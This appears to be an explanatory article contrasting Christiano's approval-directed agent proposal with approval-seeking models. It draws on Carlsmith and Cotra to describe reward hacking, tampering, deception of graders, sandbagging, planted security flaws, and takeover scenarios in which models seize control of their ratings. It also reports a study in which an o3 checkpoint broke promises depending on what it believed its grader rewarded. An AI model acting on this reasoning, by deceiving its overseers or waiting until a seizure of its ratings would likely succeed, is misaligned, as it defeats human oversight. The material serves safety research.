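# Approval-directed agents and approval-seeking models: whether a safety proposal and a failure can be kept apart

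## What it means for an AI to act on approval

In AI safety research, approval is a person's or supervising system's judgement of an AI agent's actions. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed making AI systems safe by building approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. Separate research examines a failure in which training produces approval-seekers, models that pursue high ratings for their own sake and would deceive or manipulate people to get them. Both kinds of agent predict how someone would rate each available action and choose the one with the highest predicted rating.

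Suppose a small firm asks an AI assistant to match every payment in a year of bank statements to an invoice, and the assistant finds forty payments with no invoice. It can report the gaps, which leaves its supervisor with a week of phone calls, or it can make up a plausible invoice number for each payment and hand over books that look complete. The supervisor is busy and rates the work from the summary page. She would give the honest report six out of ten and the falsified books nine. If she spent an afternoon going through the statements herself, she would give the honest report eight and the falsified books zero.

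An approval-directed agent reports the gaps. It tries to estimate the rating that the supervisor would give after an afternoon with the statements, which is eight for reporting the gaps and zero for handing over clean books. It chooses this way even though she will never spend that afternoon and will enter a six. An approval-seeker tries to get the highest rating that she will actually enter, so it hands over the clean books. If it expected her to check, it would report the gaps too, and its work would look exactly like the approval-directed agent's.

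The supervisor in this story is lied to. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case without a lie, in which a personal assistant learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on addictive games, because a person who mainly wants to play games is easier to predict and so easier to please. The high ratings that follow are sincere, although the user might never have agreed to the change beforehand. "What the overseer would say on reflection" is ambiguous here, since the user would say different things before and after the games. Kumar and colleagues resolve this in their formal model by defining the assistant's true objective as the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences from before any manipulation.

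### Reward, policy and episode

Most of the debate concerns agents that come out of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model tries actions and receives a number for them, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the response, so the policy π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. In the standard formulation, which appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

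r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0, only the reward for the present step counts.

Unlike a video game, a helpful answer does not come with a score. Developers of language models therefore usually train a second model on human preferences and use its output as the reward, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The overseer is the person or system whose judgement of the actions counts. It may be a human supervisor, as in the firm, or software such as this second model.

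An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well. In the simplest language-model training, it is one prompt and one response. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines it more exactly as the unit of time such that training does not actively penalise a model for ignoring what its actions cause afterwards. If the supervisor rates the books on Friday and training uses no later information, a tax inspection the following spring lies outside the episode, because a model would lose no reward by ignoring it. This definition can differ from everyday usage, in which people might call a whole game of chess one episode however the model is trained.

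Kumar and colleagues also distinguish reward as evaluation, which measures how well a policy does the intended task, from reward as feedback, which is the number the learning algorithm receives. In the firm, evaluation would measure whether the books match the bank statements, and feedback is the rating on the form. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the feedback, so that maximising it amounts to doing the task. Kumar and colleagues expect this assumption to fail in many important applications, because the agent and its raters are parts of the same world and one can affect the other.

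### Reward hacking, tampering and motive

Reward hacking is earning high reward for behaviour that the designers did not want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an OpenAI agent learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points, and never finished the race. The made-up invoice numbers are also reward hacking.

Tampering is changing the source or the record of the feedback instead of doing what the feedback was supposed to reward. An assistant that changed its six to a ten in the firm's database would tamper with the record. The one that hooks its user on games tampers with the source. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction between rewriting the program that computes an agent's reward, or that program's output, and influencing the human feedback from which the program learns.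 The paper counts all of these as tampering with the reward function.

The line between hacking and tampering is blurred, and Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is hard to define precisely. In their model of the personal assistant, feedback is corrupt whenever a user's reported preferences differ from their idealised ones, and biased information can cause that difference. By that standard, the made-up invoice numbers corrupt the supervisor's rating just as an edit to the database would.

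Neither term implies a motive. The boat agent looped because looping had earned points, and it needed no concept of points to do so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases from reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader (their word for whatever scores or monitors its output) and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. An approval-seeker needs at least that much, since a model cannot want a rating without some representation of ratings.

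A model can want a high rating terminally, meaning for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. Carlsmith compares models to widget engineers who want good performance reviews. One engineer values good reviews in themselves, while another wants them in order to get a raise and, eventually, a nicer house. If the company stopped tying pay to reviews, only the first engineer would still care about them. An approval-seeker resembles the first engineer. A model that seeks high ratings in order to gain power later is a separate danger, which Carlsmith calls scheming.

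Overseers can also confuse means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine things people want as ends with things they want only as means. The supervisor likes clean books because they are usually correct. If she gives points for cleanness, she has put a means into the reward, and a model can then earn points for books that are clean but incorrect.

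### Three meanings of "approval"

"Approval" can refer to a training signal, a rule for choosing actions, or a model's goal. Much of the confusion between the proposal and the failure comes from switching between these meanings.

As a training signal, approval is a rating that goes into the learning algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it through preferences between actions. If the human would rather have the agent take action a₁ than a₂ in situation s, then δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂), where δ is the feedback. Ordinary reward covers an action's immediate results, whereas approval should also account for its long-term consequences. For example, a supervisor who foresees a tax inspection can give made-up numbers a low rating today. The definition places no condition on how the agent works internally.

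In Christiano's procedure, an agent uses approval when it decides what to do. It estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The rating is hypothetical, so the overseer doesn't have to give one. An engineer with a good enough predictor of the overseer's opinions could in principle program this rule directly, with no training on approval.

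When a model's goal is approval as an outcome in the world, it chooses actions by whether they will bring that outcome about, much as a chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate. Honest work is one way to get a high rating, and the model will do it when it is the best way available. Other ways include giving a false report, changing the overseer's tastes and editing the ratings database. If the rating is the model's only goal, that goal gives it no reason to avoid these methods.

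The approval-directed agent and the approval-seeker look alike from outside because both use a predicted rating. The agent uses it as advice about the action, while the approval-seeker uses it as a forecast of what the action will cause. In the invoice case, the honest report scores higher on the advice, eight to zero, but the clean books score higher on the forecast, nine to six.

The same training signal could produce either agent. Suppose the supervisor always checks the statements before she rates. Reporting the gaps then gets the most reward, so a model that follows Christiano's rule, one that seeks the rating and one that aims only for accurate books all get the same amount. Reward alone can't lead the algorithm to favour one of them. Højmark and colleagues make the general point that a model pursuing its grader's judgement behaves just like one pursuing the intended goal whenever the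 grader rewards the intended behaviour. If the supervisor instead rates from the summary page, the approval-seeker's behaviour gets more reward.

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders to distinguish between the models' possible motives. They used checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a checkpoint further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only with a certain tool, but to get access rights for the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when trained on documents in which the grader rewards completion,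 and in 9% when trained on those in which the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. This is evidence that the model was not simply doing what its developers intended, but it does not show that the model was an approval-seeker in the strict sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means. An approval-directed agent with the grader as its overseer would also change its behaviour on learning that the grader had different standards, because its whole procedure is to follow the overseer's standards. Telling the two agents apart would require a case where the action the overseer would favour after careful thought differs from the action that would earn the best rating.

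### The question and the positions

The difference between the proposal and the failure may disappear once the agent can influence its rating. They were easy to separate in the invoice story because it supplied both of the supervisor's ratings. A real agent cannot observe what its supervisor would say on reflection and has to infer it from evidence. That evidence may consist largely of ratings she entered in a hurry, or after the agent's own actions had changed her mind.

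Christiano holds that an agent can take guidance from its overseer's judgement without trying to manipulate it. Carlsmith calls a model that does aim at its own evaluation a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", and leaves open whether training will produce one. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, has argued that an agent that aims to find the plans an evaluator scores highest has reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. If so, the proposed agent would itself be an example of the failure. *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) tries to defend the proposal, building on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. It argues that if the overseer's current self judges each plan, a plan to brainwash him will generally score badly. These views differ on whether an action can change its own rating, whether the agent plans ahead for later ratings, and which motivation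 training on approval produces.

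## Christiano's proposal: take the action the overseer would rate highest

Christiano set out his proposal in a December 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*, which describes a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote this rating as a function V(a), the extent to which the human operator would, upon reflection, consider action a good. Arthur cannot observe V(a), so it compares actions by their expected rating. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that Hugh would rate an action 0.9 and a 30% chance that he would rate it 0.2, the expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Arthur would therefore prefer an action that Hugh would certainly rate 0.7.

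The rule is easy to write down for an AI that understands ordinary language. Christiano imagines a system that can assign a probability to any sentence. A short program would use it to estimate the score, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each available action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The program would then take the action with the highest estimated score.

Arthur does not need to contain a copy of Hugh. A reader of *Recent AI safety work*, a post collecting Christiano's writing on the subject, asked how Arthur would differ from an uploaded human mind. Christiano replied that Arthur only predicts what Hugh would approve of. A goal-directed agent likewise predicts which actions will have good consequences without simulating the universe. Developers could therefore build a crude approval-directed agent with existing technology and improve its predictions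 later.

### Actions instead of outcomes

Most thinking about AI safety at the time concerned goal-directed agents, which choose actions to bring about some outcome. Christiano suggested that an agent should instead choose the action its overseer would most approve of. In chess, an agent that aims to win may play a move that looks like a blunder to Hugh, the overseer, because it has calculated further ahead than he can. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, plays the move that Hugh would think best after studying the position.

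Arthur may therefore play worse chess, but its overseer has a much easier job. To rank outcomes properly, Hugh would have to evaluate whole futures, which might last billions of years and be as strange to him as the present would be to the first farmers. Christiano thinks this would take knowledge humanity doesn't have, and that Hugh might have to become a radically different person to do it. But Hugh only needs to know what the AI knows in order to rate its action well enough to guide it.

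*Abstract approval-direction* illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a diamond. Hugh could find out which one if he reflected long enough. But to steer the AI towards the right box, he only has to work out which is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and thinking time. If he thinks for at least that long with at least that much evidence, an AI that predicts his opinion will do as well as one that predicts where the diamond is.

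This kind of reflection is modest enough that people could do it and record the results as training data. They may still find it difficult to know everything the AI knows when its knowledge is not in a form that people can read. One of Christiano's key open questions is whether AI assistants could help people understand everything that their AI systems "understand".

### The case for safety

Builders who give a goal-directed AI the wrong goal may not be able to correct it later. An agent that wants X generally wants to keep wanting X, because it will get less X if its goal changes. Christiano calls this danger lock-in, and he worries that an AI could also get stuck with a bad decision theory (a rule for what counts as a rational choice), bad starting assumptions about what is probable, or a bad way of handling infinite quantities.

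Arthur has no such commitments to defend. It makes any change to its reasoning, its decision procedure or even its overseer that Hugh would approve of, and it looks for flaws in itself if Hugh wants it to. Philosophical mistakes also matter less, because if Arthur's best theory of rational choice recommended something repugnant, Hugh would rate that action low and Arthur would not take it.

The same reasoning applies when an operator tells an AI to shut down but the AI believes it could serve people better by staying on. A goal-directed agent would have a reason to resist, whereas an approval-directed agent considers how the operator would rate shutting down, and shuts down if the rating is high. Christiano also discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. Even an AI that is poor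 at predicting human opinion could predict that the user would not approve.

AI safety researchers call this willingness to accept correction corrigibility. Christiano admits that his proposal does little to explain how a reasoner could recognise that its own thinking may be flawed. Arthur behaves cautiously because Hugh would want it to, so Hugh has to work out when caution is needed.

Arthur's stability also depends on Hugh. Arthur remains approval-directed as long as Hugh would disapprove of changes that would make Arthur stop being so, and an overseer who would carelessly approve such changes could undo the design. Christiano expects Arthur to want a wiser and better-informed overseer, just as a goal-directed agent wants to know more. He therefore expects the overseer to change over time but keep the same values.

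Christiano's remaining argument is that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially, Christiano predicts that Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and that people would soon notice unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would itself have a reason to hide the problem. Christiano thinks Arthur would often fail gracefully too if Arthur misunderstood Hugh or if the designers described the rating process wrongly.

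The firm with the missing invoices is a hard case for this argument. If the supervisor were so careless that she based even her considered rating on the summary page alone, the falsified books would score highest and Arthur would hand them over. She would have preferred books that looked complete, without meaning to approve of concealment. An apathetic overseer whose ratings are vague may well produce a half-hearted agent, but one whose ratings consistently favour good appearances can produce an agent that hides problems skilfully.

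### The weaker of Arthur and Hugh

Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. If Arthur sees a winning sacrifice that Hugh would rate as a blunder even after long study, Arthur does not play it. He also does not play a brilliant move that Hugh would recognise if he cannot predict that Hugh would recognise it. Christiano concludes that the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. This matters most when a task requires plans that Hugh cannot follow.

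Hugh still has reasons to want Arthur. The simplest is that Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once while he rests. The imagined Hugh can also be much more capable than the real one, because he can think about each decision for longer than would be practical and can use powerful computers, a staff of assistants and hindsight.

Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine instead of its final move. Christiano argues that if Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second, and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about every one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Each step can be within his understanding, even if he could not follow the combined result.

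Christiano's larger plan for lifting the limit is bootstrapping, in which each agent helps to oversee a more capable one. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly smarter than himself. With that agent's help, he can judge one slightly smarter still. Christiano expected this to continue until the limit was set by the available technology rather than the overseer. He thought the process required only that the early overseers recognise genuine improvements and approve of moving to stronger overseers.

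Later in December 2014, Christiano described a way to do this without building a new overseer at each stage. An action's rating is whatever Hugh would say if he were asked about the action instead of Arthur carrying it out. Before answering, Hugh may consult another instance of Arthur, which he also oversees, and he may consult a further instance to oversee that one. This definition covers the whole chain of consultations before Arthur takes its first action.

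In practice, the developers would put some of Arthur's proposals to the real Hugh and train a model on his answers. Arthur would be little help at first, but as it learned, it would help Hugh give better answers, which would then be better training data. In the discussion of *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano describes the agent as maximising the approval of Hugh and Arthur combined. With infinite computing power, the result would resemble an emulated Hugh with unlimited time, who could make copies of himself, give them parts of the problem and see their answers immediately.

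Christiano preferred this path because small changes to the overseer are more predictable than one large change. However, each stage then depends on the advice given at the stage before. If Arthur leads Hugh to misjudge some kind of action, Hugh's mistaken ratings become training data for a more capable Arthur. Byrnes defends approval-direction in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, but he rejects iterated distillation and amplification, the family of training methods that Christiano later developed from this idea, because he doubts that any of them would work very well.

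### Approval of Arthur's reasoning

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and prediction can itself be a goal. Arthur might perform a calculation because it will help make the prediction accurate. The approval-directed agent would then contain a goal-directed process, which might bring back the dangers of goal-directed agents.

Christiano answers by applying the rule to the steps of Arthur's thinking as well. Arthur then performs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly. Christiano calls such an agent internally approval-directed. He argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps that Hugh rates highly will add up to behaviour that Hugh approves of, just as steps towards X add up to behaviour that achieves X.

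This is also his main defence against an agent that exploits its overseer's mistakes. Hugh may rate a bad action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find and take it. To exploit the mistake deliberately, the agent has to look for actions that Hugh misjudges. Hugh would disapprove of that search, so an internally approval-directed Arthur would not start it.

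In the firm, the assistant would have to work out which false entries the supervisor would miss. She might rate the finished books highly, but she would be unlikely to approve of that reasoning, so judging the reasoning protects her when she misjudges the result. The protection is weaker if she cannot follow the reasoning, or if an innocent-looking step such as "list the formats that invoice numbers usually take" still leads to the false entries.

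*Abstract approval-direction* compares two ways to organise an agent's internal decisions. In the first, the agent makes each internal decision to maximise V(a), the approval of its final action. In the second, each internal decision i has its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the options at that step. In the firm, the first method would favour any thought that led to highly rated books, while the second would rank each thought by whether it was a good one to have.

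Christiano prefers separate functions where they are feasible. He notes that backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each part of a neural network contributed to its error, can be understood as a crude link between approval of the final action and approval of internal steps. If the link is too crude, a developer may intend the second standard but end up with the first. Christiano does not find the first standard very worrying, because bad final actions would still score badly. This reasoning does not apply to bad actions that Hugh mistakenly rates highly, which are the ones internal approval-direction is supposed to deal with.

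An obvious difficulty is that Arthur can't check every operation for Hugh's approval. A processor moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. If Arthur first had to work out whether Hugh would approve of the move, it would have to move data between registers to do so, and each of those moves would need approval in turn, so Arthur would never begin.

Christiano replies that goal-directed agents also stop reasoning about their goals at some level. A chess program does not evaluate whether each machine instruction will help it win; it runs code that a programmer wrote because she expected it to help. At the lowest level, Arthur can likewise follow fixed instructions and simple rules of thumb without reasoning about approval. The programmer, or Arthur itself, would choose and refine these rules to produce approved behaviour.

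One reader of the essay objected that each level of oversight can solve the problem for the level above it but then has the same problem itself. Christiano answered that the problem arises only if a goal-directed process lies beneath the lowest approval-directed level. Simple rules have no goal that deception could serve. This reply deals with the logical regress, but developers still have to know that the lowest level contains no goal-directed search, and they cannot learn that about a large neural network by reading the program.

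### Scoring a risky bridge

Even if Arthur predicts honestly and Hugh knows everything relevant, poorly designed ratings can lead to reckless behaviour. In *Approval directed agents*, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold.

Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to the other. If the bridge is sound, crossing gets 1 and a detour gets 0, and if it will collapse, the scores are reversed. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, so it expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour. It drives onto the bridge because Hugh rates a needless detour as low as a fatal fall.

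One remedy is for Hugh to base his ratings on how good or bad each result would be. He can keep 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collapse, but give the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, since its only drawback is the extra time, and 1 when the bridge will collapse. Christiano gives no scores for the detour, so these are only illustrative.

| Hugh's ratings | Action | Bridge sound (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
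|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded | Detour | 0.995 | 1 | 0.99505 |

With graded ratings, the detour's expected score is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505, so Arthur takes the long way round. The margin is small, and Arthur would cross the bridge again if Hugh took off more than about 0.0101 for a needless detour. The ratings therefore have to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. If Hugh found detours slightly annoying and scored needless ones at 0.9, Arthur would take the bridge.

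Alternatively, Hugh can rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Crossing then gets a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. With a 1% chance of collapse, the detour is the best decision and gets a rating of 1, even if Hugh knows the bridge would have held. Hugh can do this only if he understands what Arthur knows and which possibilities it is considering. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies.

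Arthur does nothing deceptive in this example, and the bad result comes entirely from how Hugh scores. The example also shows a drawback of the hindsight that Christiano offers the imagined Hugh. An overseer who knows more than the agent can tell which action would have turned out best, but he may poorly guide an agent that has to choose without his knowledge.

### Christiano's own doubts

Christiano raised three main concerns in the 2014 essay. The first was whether approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and the second was whether developers could define approval through examples alone. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He thought this was probably the most important question for further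 research and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

He then described several other problems, beginning with changes in the overseer's motives. Someone who thinks for a very long time may come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they are living in a simulation. The "rating on reflection" would then come from a person whose priorities the real Hugh does not share. Christiano's remedy is to limit the reflection to something like a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. This makes the overseer more predictable but gives up some of the long deliberation that was supposed to make him more capable.

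Another problem is a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it no longer has to. Suppose the designers try to describe Hugh but accidentally describe some other intelligent overseer. That overseer would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because Hugh would otherwise notice the mistake and fix it. Arthur would then deceive Hugh by following its rule correctly. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because a failed description of Hugh probably won't describe a different mind of similar intelligence.

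Christiano is less sure when Arthur learns about approval from examples. In this version, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will enter for each possible action, if he enters one, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Someone other than Hugh might enter ratings, and Arthur might follow them as soon as it expects them to appear. In the worst case, Arthur would give the intruder the chance to enter false ratings by acting on the expectation of them.

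Christiano claimed that Arthur would still make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements, but Wei Dai, another researcher, disputed this in the comments. Christiano also wrote that he would not want to use this version in a high-stakes situation. In the later *Abstract approval-direction*, he listed manipulation as a concern about training on human ratings, because the agent's proposals would be optimised for approval and merely looking at one might distort the human's judgement.

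The last problem is that Arthur may be unable to work out what Hugh approves of. Christiano doubts that this is serious. An AI that cannot predict Hugh's approval will probably be well below human ability in general, and even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Simple misunderstandings should make Arthur inert. For deeper ones, Hugh can approve of Arthur's decision to consult him. In high-stakes settings, Hugh should sometimes insist on being consulted even when Arthur already knows what he wants, so that Arthur also asks when it wrongly believes it knows.

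Christiano later reversed one of the essay's conclusions. In 2014 he doubted that approval-directed agents could come from black-box search, which tests many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, without looking at how they work. His reasons were that there was little data on approval and that designers would have no control over the agents' inner workings. An agent that maximised reported approval in tests also might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximise their number of descendants.

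In a later note, he wrote that powerful black-box search or stochastic gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents after all. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error on a few examples. He made it his main priority to handle this case or understand exactly what stood in the way. He also noted that this training most resembles learning from examples, the version he had been least comfortable with in 2014. Developers can't directly specify the rating Hugh would give on reflection, so they have to rely on the ratings he actually enters.

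## Models that want approval for its own sake

An overseer who trains a model on the ratings she enters may end up with a model that wants those ratings. Such a model belongs to a wider class that Carlsmith calls reward-on-the-episode seekers. He suggests that some models will understand the process that trains them and try to score well in it, which he calls training-gaming. Reward-on-the-episode seekers do this because they intrinsically value some part of the process that rewards them in the current episode. Carlsmith uses "reward" for any feedback that training uses to adjust a model, so the bookkeeping supervisor's ratings count.

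Such models could value different parts of the process, such as a sensor reading, a number in a database or an evaluator's judgement. An approval-seeker values the evaluator's approval. Carlsmith warns that models that value different parts might behave very differently in new situations. An assistant that cares about the number in the firm's database can get what it wants by editing the database, but one that cares about the supervisor's sincere good opinion has to influence what she thinks.

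If the supervisor checks every entry and gives top marks only for accurate books, four kinds of assistant in Carlsmith's taxonomy could earn them. A "training saint" wants what the training rewards, here accurate books. A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" wants something that merely correlated with accuracy, such as an invoice number beside every payment, and does well as long as no invoices are missing. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the marks, or the approval behind them. A schemer wants the marks as a way to help itself or other AIs gain power later.

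When people train a model on their approval, Carlsmith takes the specified goal to be whatever they approve of, such as honesty, rather than the approval itself. By that standard, a model that wants approval for its own sake has the wrong goal even if it gets perfect ratings.

### Why the limit to the episode matters

Carlsmith thinks people sometimes move too quickly from "the model wants the reward that training pushes it towards" to "the model wants as much reward as possible for all time". An approval-seeker that cares only about the current episode has no reason to pursue a plan that would bring it approval only after the episode ends.

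Carlsmith considers a case in which no AI could seize power from people for at least six months. A model that cares only about what happens within a shorter episode has no incentive to help with a takeover. If it learned that other AIs were planning one, and telling its developers would raise its reward, it would have a reason to tell them. He also expects a short horizon to keep a model's ambitions modest. A model asked to make three to five paperclips before 5 p.m. can get nearly everything it wants without seizing power. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time and space always has a use for more resources.

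This is reassuring only if episodes stay short. Companies that want AI systems to carry out long projects may train them on long episodes, and a model could then plan months ahead while caring only about the current episode. Developers could also extend an episode by accident. Suppose the supervisor lowers her autumn rating after a tax inspection in spring, and training uses the new rating. This corrects a hasty rating, but it also gives the assistant a reason to care about everything that happens before the inspection, including whether anyone discovers the false entries.

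Carlsmith describes an extreme case of this, a model that wants nobody ever to edit the reward recorded for its episode. The model would have reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely to protect that record. He does not count this model as a reward-on-the-episode seeker, but he considers it close enough to one that developers should be careful about revising old rewards.

### Sycophants and schemers

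Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, drew an earlier version of this contrast in a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that he designs. Some candidates are saints, who want to look after his long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes him happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of his instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. All three types can pass his tests, because he can judge only what he sees and understands.

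A sycophant model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Cotra's examples include a financial adviser model that puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns please them, and a biotechnology model that secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly produce the cures. Both models harm the people whose approval they seek, and they need no other goal to do so.

Her example of a schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always improves its drugs, so it develops a desire to understand both. Later it works out that it is in training and that its developers would remove this desire if it got in the way. It therefore designs drugs exactly as they want until it is out of their control and can build the particle colliders it wants.

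Carlsmith took the word "schemer" from Cotra. A schemer and an approval-seeker may behave the same way for years, but the schemer will accept a low rating if doing so brings it closer to power. A pure approval-seeker would not accept one for any gain outside the episode.

### From good behaviour to control of the ratings

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes such a model as it gains more options. In the essay, a fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex on human feedback across many kinds of work and takes only simple safety precautions. Cotra assumes this to show what more serious safety work would have to prevent, and does not claim that a real company would be so careless.

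Alex behaves well wherever its evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. Magma can penalise Alex for making prejudiced remarks or carelessly deleting a codebase, and Cotra expects simple measures to remove most such problems.

Flattery becomes worthwhile when the evaluators' impressions affect the rating. Cotra compares Alex to a barista who acts more charming to get tips. Alex could present itself as more hardworking and ethical than it is, or as sharing the evaluator's politics. It could also focus on what evaluators look at, for example by improving the daily efficiency of Magma's supply chain while leaving it more exposed to rare but costly shortages.

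Deception earns Alex more reward when it knows something its evaluators would penalize it for saying. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it. Even if the evaluators were entirely sincere, their mistaken belief would be enough to make them reward a lie.

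Better evaluators would leave fewer of these opportunities, but Cotra expects Alex to adapt and look for mistakes that they also miss. Honesty would at best score as well as training-gaming, and only if Alex could never see during training that dishonesty would score higher. The same problem arises when people discover a deception later and give it very low approval. Cotra's 2021 post notes that this could teach a sycophant to correct its overseers' mistakes or to cover its tracks, and people might be unable to tell which it had learned.

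Cotra worries that a model that uses flattery and white lies will do something much worse when it has the chance. She does not regard the flattery and lies themselves as an existential danger, since consultants and politicians use them all the time. Magma eventually puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies work much faster than people and improve their own hardware and software, until the human researchers can judge little beyond whether profits are rising and people seem better off. If the copies could take permanent control of their ratings, they could give themselves the maximum every time.

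Evaluators cannot match that offer by always giving the maximum rating, because ratings teach a model only if better work gets more than worse work. Suppose, for illustration, that good service gets an average of eight out of ten, a successful seizure of the ratings gets ten and a failed attempt gets zero. If the chance of success is p, an attempt has an expected rating of 10p, which is higher than eight once p exceeds 0.8. A model could therefore cooperate for a long time and then stop once it became strong enough to pass that threshold, without any change in its goals.

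Alex would seize different things depending on which part of the process it values. If it wants a number in a datacentre, it could take over the datacentre and edit the number. If it wants evaluators to enter high ratings, it could take them hostage. Hostages wouldn't help if Alex wants people to believe it is doing a good job, so Cotra expects that version to take control of everything people can see of its work. An approval-seeker that values sincere approval would have little use for openly coercing its overseers and strong reason to deceive them.

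### Whether an approval-seeker is safer than a schemer

Carlsmith considers schemers more frightening than reward-on-the-episode seekers. One reason is that developers can give a reward-on-the-episode seeker an "honest test", in which showing its true motives really is its best option. For example, they might give it control of everything that determines its reward and see whether it awards itself the maximum. It should take the offer even if it expects them to retrain it afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens after the episode. A schemer might decline, since it could gain far more by continuing to hide its motives. Developers also don't know what a schemer wants, so they don't know what to offer it.

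The offer has to match the model's motive. Control of a database would not tempt an assistant that wants its supervisor's sincere good opinion. The model also has to believe the offer, which is difficult if its developers have deceived it in other tests. Training a model against what it does in an honest test may only teach it to hide its motives.

Approval-seekers are also preferable to schemers because they have less reason to hide what they can do. Carlsmith imagines asking a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. People who could not do this themselves can still see whether the banana appears and reward the model if it does. An approval-seeker would try its best, whereas a schemer might hide its skill by failing on purpose. A schemer might also insert security flaws into its developers' code for later use, which Carlsmith calls early undermining. He compares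 an approval-seeker's bad work to software that impresses a manager who knows nothing about programming, and a schemer's to software that secretly embezzles from the company.

He does not think the difference is always this large. A schemer that fails a test on purpose or plants a flaw risks getting caught, so it may behave perfectly until it is almost certain to succeed. Until then, it would be about as safe to use as an approval-seeker. An approval-seeker with a long episode could also behave much like a schemer, because it might have to hide its motives to keep people from shutting it down before the episode ends.

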